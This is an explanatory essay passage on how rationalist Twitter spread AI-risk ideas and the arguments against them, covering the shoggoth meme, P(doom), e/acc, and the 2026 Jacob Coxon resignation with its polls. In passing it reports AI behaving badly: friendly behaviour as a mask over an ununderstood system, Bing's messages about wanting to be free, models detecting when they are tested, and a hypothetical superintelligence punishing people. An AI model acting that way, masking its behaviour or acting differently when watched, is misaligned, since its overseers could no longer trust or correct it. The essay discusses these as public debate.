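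Progressive critics thought the scene's political openness brought it uncomfortably close to more openly right-wing circles. Burton describes members as willing to discuss almost any view and contemptuous of "wokeness". Alterman told her that people in the metatribe were "allergic to political ideology" and borrowed ideas from every side. Alterman's description answers the charge that members share right-wing beliefs, but a group with no ideology of its own can still give people from right-wing circles an audience.

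Nobody has published a representative survey of TPOT's politics. In *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han cites a 2024 survey of Alexander's readers, who overlap with TPOT but are a different population. In that survey, 35% identified as liberal, 30% as social democratic and about 20% as libertarian. Han still criticised some rationalists for engaging seriously with Nick Land, a philosopher associated with the far right.

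Critics also complain that postrationalists have produced little. Yudkowsky joked in December 2020 that they were "way too post" to have a shared thesis. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* disagrees and attributes three main ideas to them: that believing false things can sometimes be rational, that thought and nature may not follow universal laws, and that the rationalist outlook is too negative and too utilitarian. *Metarationality*, by a sympathiser, jokes that rationality had supplied exciting tools for thinking, while metarationality supplied only "lousy Kegan stages". The author thought this complaint would be fair if Kegan's theory were all that metarationality offered.

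Part of the disagreement is about what counts as output. Worley says the aim is to live differently. If so, essays are a poor measure of success, but it is much harder for anyone else to check whether the ideas work. Perhaps five to seven people had told Worley that his writing was important to them. He thinks no postrationalist has yet matched Yudkowsky's ability to change readers' lives, although Chapman comes closest.

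## How did Twitter spread AI-risk ideas and the arguments against them?

On Twitter, outsiders often first encountered rationalist talk about AI through pictures, jokes or single numbers, which people could repeat without knowing the arguments behind them. The best-documented example is the "shoggoth", a drawing of a language model as a monster with a smiling mask.

### The shoggoth

Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's horror novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, in which an ancient civilisation creates shapeless slaves that bring about its collapse. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci trace the comparison with AI to June 2015, when a Reddit user asked whether a computer had created a shoggoth. The user was describing a computer-generated image of a many-eyed animal that someone had posted, not the system that made it.

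The comparison with language models came on 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Twitter user had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, so they had modified it to be understandable. @TetraspaceWest, an account on the edge of the rationalist community, replied with a crude drawing of two nearly identical creatures, labelled "GPT-3" and "GPT-3 + RLHF". The second had a small smiley-face mask. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind the raters prefer. The drawing suggested that this training made the model look friendly without changing much underneath. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* recorded about 71,000 views and 621 likes for the reply a little over two months later.

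In January 2023 ideas were still moving between LessWrong, Scott Alexander's blog and Twitter. On 14 January janus, whose essay *Simulators* had appeared on LessWrong the previous September, posted a version of the drawing with a speech bubble in which the masked creature said that it simply exhibited behaviours its creators had engineered. Alexander discussed *Simulators* on his blog that month, and @TetraspaceWest posted a coloured "astral codex ten edition" of the drawing on 26 January.

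On 5 February @anthrupad turned the creature into a diagram of how developers train a chatbot. The monstrous body stood for the first stage, training on a huge amount of internet text. A human face stood for further training on a smaller set of labelled examples, and the smiley face stood for RLHF.

On 22 February Elon Musk posted a computer-generated shoggoth with the polite wording of a chatbot's refusal. The post collected 72,000 likes before he deleted it, over 100 times as many as Know Your Meme recorded for the original. Anyone who had used ChatGPT could get the joke without knowing what RLHF was. In early March Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, restored the technical explanation in a thread based on @anthrupad's diagram. The thread received nearly 700,000 views.

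The shoggoth appeared in the Financial Times in April. On 30 May, five months after the first drawing, The New York Times published an article about the meme by its technology columnist Kevin Roose. *Behold the AI shoggoth*, by Farrell and Shalizi, reports that a friend in the industry had earlier congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth" after a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages about wanting to be free and alive.

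The shoggoth meme was already popular when the press picked it up. Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 relevant posts from February 2014 to January 2024. Posting rose steeply from February 2023 and then fell, and the New York Times article only briefly interrupted the decline. Their search required both the word "shoggoth" and an AI-related term, so it would have missed posts that shared the picture without naming it.

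The drawing's meaning changed as it spread. Its creator told Roose that a shoggoth thinks in a way humans don't understand, and that the comparison didn't necessarily imply that AI was evil or sentient. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) quotes this explanation but interprets the creature as indifferent to human needs. A commenter on Know Your Meme used the picture to warn that humanity was not on track to survive. In The Economist, Farrell and Shalizi used it to argue that language models resemble much older systems, namely markets and bureaucracies.

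The meme preserved one concern about AI safety, that good behaviour may be a thin layer over a system nobody understands. It left out most of the argument for AI risk, including any reason to think that the creature has dangerous goals, would resist correction, or could overpower anyone, so a person could agree that language models are strange and still consider them harmless.

### P(doom) and Roko's basilisk

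P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term circulated on LessWrong long before 2023, when asking for someone's P(doom) became common on Twitter and in interviews. Stating one follows the rationalist habit of putting probabilities on beliefs, but it leaves out the reasoning behind the number and often the time period and the definition of "doom".

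Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, estimates a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. A catastrophe need not kill everyone, and Hubinger's estimate covers only the next decade. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complains that people discussing existential risk often mean very different things, though he credits Hubinger with at least being clear that he meant the death of all humans.

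Roko's basilisk lost even more of its original content. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, which helped make it famous. In 2018, according to Page Six, Musk was planning a joke on Twitter about a "Rococo basilisk" when he found that the musician Grimes had made the same pun three years earlier. He contacted her, and they began dating. The joke used only the idea's name, so people could learn the name from celebrity news without hearing the argument or the objections to it.

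### Effective accelerationism

People who argued against slowing AI used the same network and many of the same jokes. On 7 March 2023, the day before Know Your Meme created its shoggoth page, a user called Beff Jezos asked whether the real shoggoth was "the doomers we made along the way". The user was a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose name parodies effective altruism.

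The first e/acc posts appeared in May 2022, and supporters developed the idea in late-night conversations on Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it much wider exposure in 2023, when he added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile and, in October, listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. In December, Forbes identified the person behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a computer hardware company.

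Verdon argues from physics that life and civilisation grow by finding better ways to capture and use energy, and that markets and technology continue this process. On this view, slowing AI would delay cures and prosperity, and regulating it would concentrate control in a few governments and companies.

The argument from physics is weak because a natural tendency isn't necessarily a good one. Growth could also continue without humans, which is the outcome people worried about AI risk want to avoid. The promise of cures doesn't settle the disagreement either, since many of those people expect the same benefits if AI remains under control. The warning about concentrated power is more serious, because any authority able to stop AI development everywhere could abuse its power, and that risk remains even if p(doom) is high.

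Verdon debated the EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in early 2024. Verdon defended competition and warned against over-regulation and central control. Leahy challenged his confidence in markets and argued that a technology as powerful as AI needed regulation. Much of their disagreement was about which institutions to trust, which is not clear from the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist".

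In 2026 a LessWrong writer asked whether e/acc existed as a movement. The writer had watched a documentary that featured Beff Jezos heavily, but could name few other prominent supporters. The writer thought some supporters hoped AI would replace humanity because they considered it better than us, while others thought AI was too slow or unimpressive to be dangerous. The writer suspected that e/acc seemed bigger than it was because it annoyed its opponents, appealed to trolls and gave journalists a colourful opposing side. One commenter agreed, calling it "a brief meme, which died".

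The writer had spoken to only about three supporters and was asking an audience that mostly disagreed with them, so this is poor evidence of the movement's size. Another commenter asked for examples of supporters who claimed that slow progress made AI safe. The writer has a better case that e/acc lacks a shared doctrine. But a loose slogan can be influential when a prominent investor adopts it, even if few people call themselves members.

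### Are there only two camps?

An attempt to map AI discussion on Twitter found more than two groups. A software developer on a fellowship chose about 50 accounts that he considered focused on high-quality discussion of AI, then used data on whom they followed to find other influential accounts. An AI model read up to 1,000 tweets from each account to check that it was really about AI. The developer then collected about 400,000 tweets, all posted after 1 March 2023, from the top 740 or so accounts. AI summarised each person's views and he used the summaries to sort the accounts into five clusters:

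- The "pragmatic safety establishment" expects catastrophic risks but thinks good engineering and institutions can manage them while development continues.
- The "high p(doom)ers" think superintelligence will kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium.
- The "frontier capability maximizers" want to reach human-level AI by building larger systems and to solve safety problems along the way.
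- The "open source democratizers" worry most about a few companies controlling AI.
- The "paradigm skeptics" doubt that today's language models will lead to human-level AI and want more attention to the harm AI does now.

Sorting people by whether they fear or welcome AI would group the first two clusters together, although they disagree about whether to keep building it. The sceptics would be hard to place, because they criticise AI companies but do not expect superintelligence soon. *Views on AI aren't binary* also rejects the division into two camps. Lambert, for example, fits neither camp. He supports openly released models and considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats seriously.

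The map is a much less reliable measure of how many people held each view. The developer picked the starting accounts by hand, so the results depend partly on whose discussion he considered good. He excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, including Musk and Andreessen, who had done much to spread these ideas to large audiences. The five clusters also depend on AI-written summaries, and a different method might have produced more or fewer of them.

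The project's second part compared political discussion of AI on Bluesky and Truth Social. After a reader questioned some of its figures, a co-author described the work as "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and said it lacked the rigour for hard conclusions.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

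Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views by the next day (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) and over 150 million by 10 September (Fortune, 2026). On 13 September, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gave a figure of 169 million. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views and may scroll past without reading. PBS was therefore wrong to report that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

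Earlier resignations drew far less attention. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million views in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. But according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, Sharma's letter drew more than 7 million. Coxon had about 150 times Sharma's views if the two-day figures are right, and about 24 times if the later figures are.

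Coxon's post spread the conclusion of the argument for AI risk more than the argument itself. He warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, but his most striking claim was about what people inside the companies believed. Colleagues could confirm that claim without showing that the belief was correct. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners in future. He also said that models now routinely detected when someone was testing them. He had given up his unvested Anthropic shares, which makes a financial motive less likely, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

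#### Why the post spread

Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon's post. Three organisations that tracked American opinion first found majority opposition to data centres in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. Lichtenberg's explanation could account for why Leike's post did less well in 2024, when few people were thinking about data centres. It is less convincing for Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning. People can also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill without fearing extinction, and there is no evidence that opponents of data centres were the people who spread Coxon's post.

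Support from colleagues made the claim harder to dismiss. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but the letter did not have the same effect.

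Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, according to Lambert. On the same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI risk. Lambert guesses that Coxon asked AI safety groups for help in private chats, but he thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. Preparation could explain a strong start, but other campaigns also prepare and rarely get this much attention.

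The remaining explanation is a cascade, in which people find a claim more believable or worth sharing because they keep seeing it. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, and that a small accident of timing can start it. A cascade fits the sudden growth, but it would fit almost any viral post, so testing this explanation would require a record of who shared the post and when. Comparing view counts cannot separate the effects of public concern, colleagues' support and press coverage, because all three changed between the earlier resignations and Coxon's.

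#### The link to rationalist Twitter

There is no good evidence that rationalist Twitter or TPOT made the post go viral. Links to effective altruism and to rationalist writing elsewhere are better supported. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says Coxon was a 2021 fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly received effective altruist funding. He also says Coxon received a scholarship from a major effective altruist funder in 2022, but this claim relies on another organisation's reading of records that no longer seem to be public.

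Goertzel, an AI researcher hostile to effective altruism, concludes that Coxon joined the AI companies to change them from within. Coxon's early interest in AI risk doesn't prove this, since he could have held those beliefs and still been alarmed by what he later saw at work. He did say he was inspired by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander co-wrote the forecast, so ideas from the rationalist community could plausibly have shaped Coxon's views without Twitter.

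#### What the polls found afterwards

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. It is harder to tell whether the post changed public opinion.

Polls published in the following weeks found widespread concern. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing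 too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

These figures do not show that the number of people expecting extinction rose, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. They differ sharply from the result of an earlier poll described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), in which only 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. An earlier Yahoo/YouGov poll had already found that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*.

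Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September, which allows a better comparison. In September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question was not about extinction, so Coxon's post could still have affected that fear, but the answers show no sign of a general turn against AI after the post. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.
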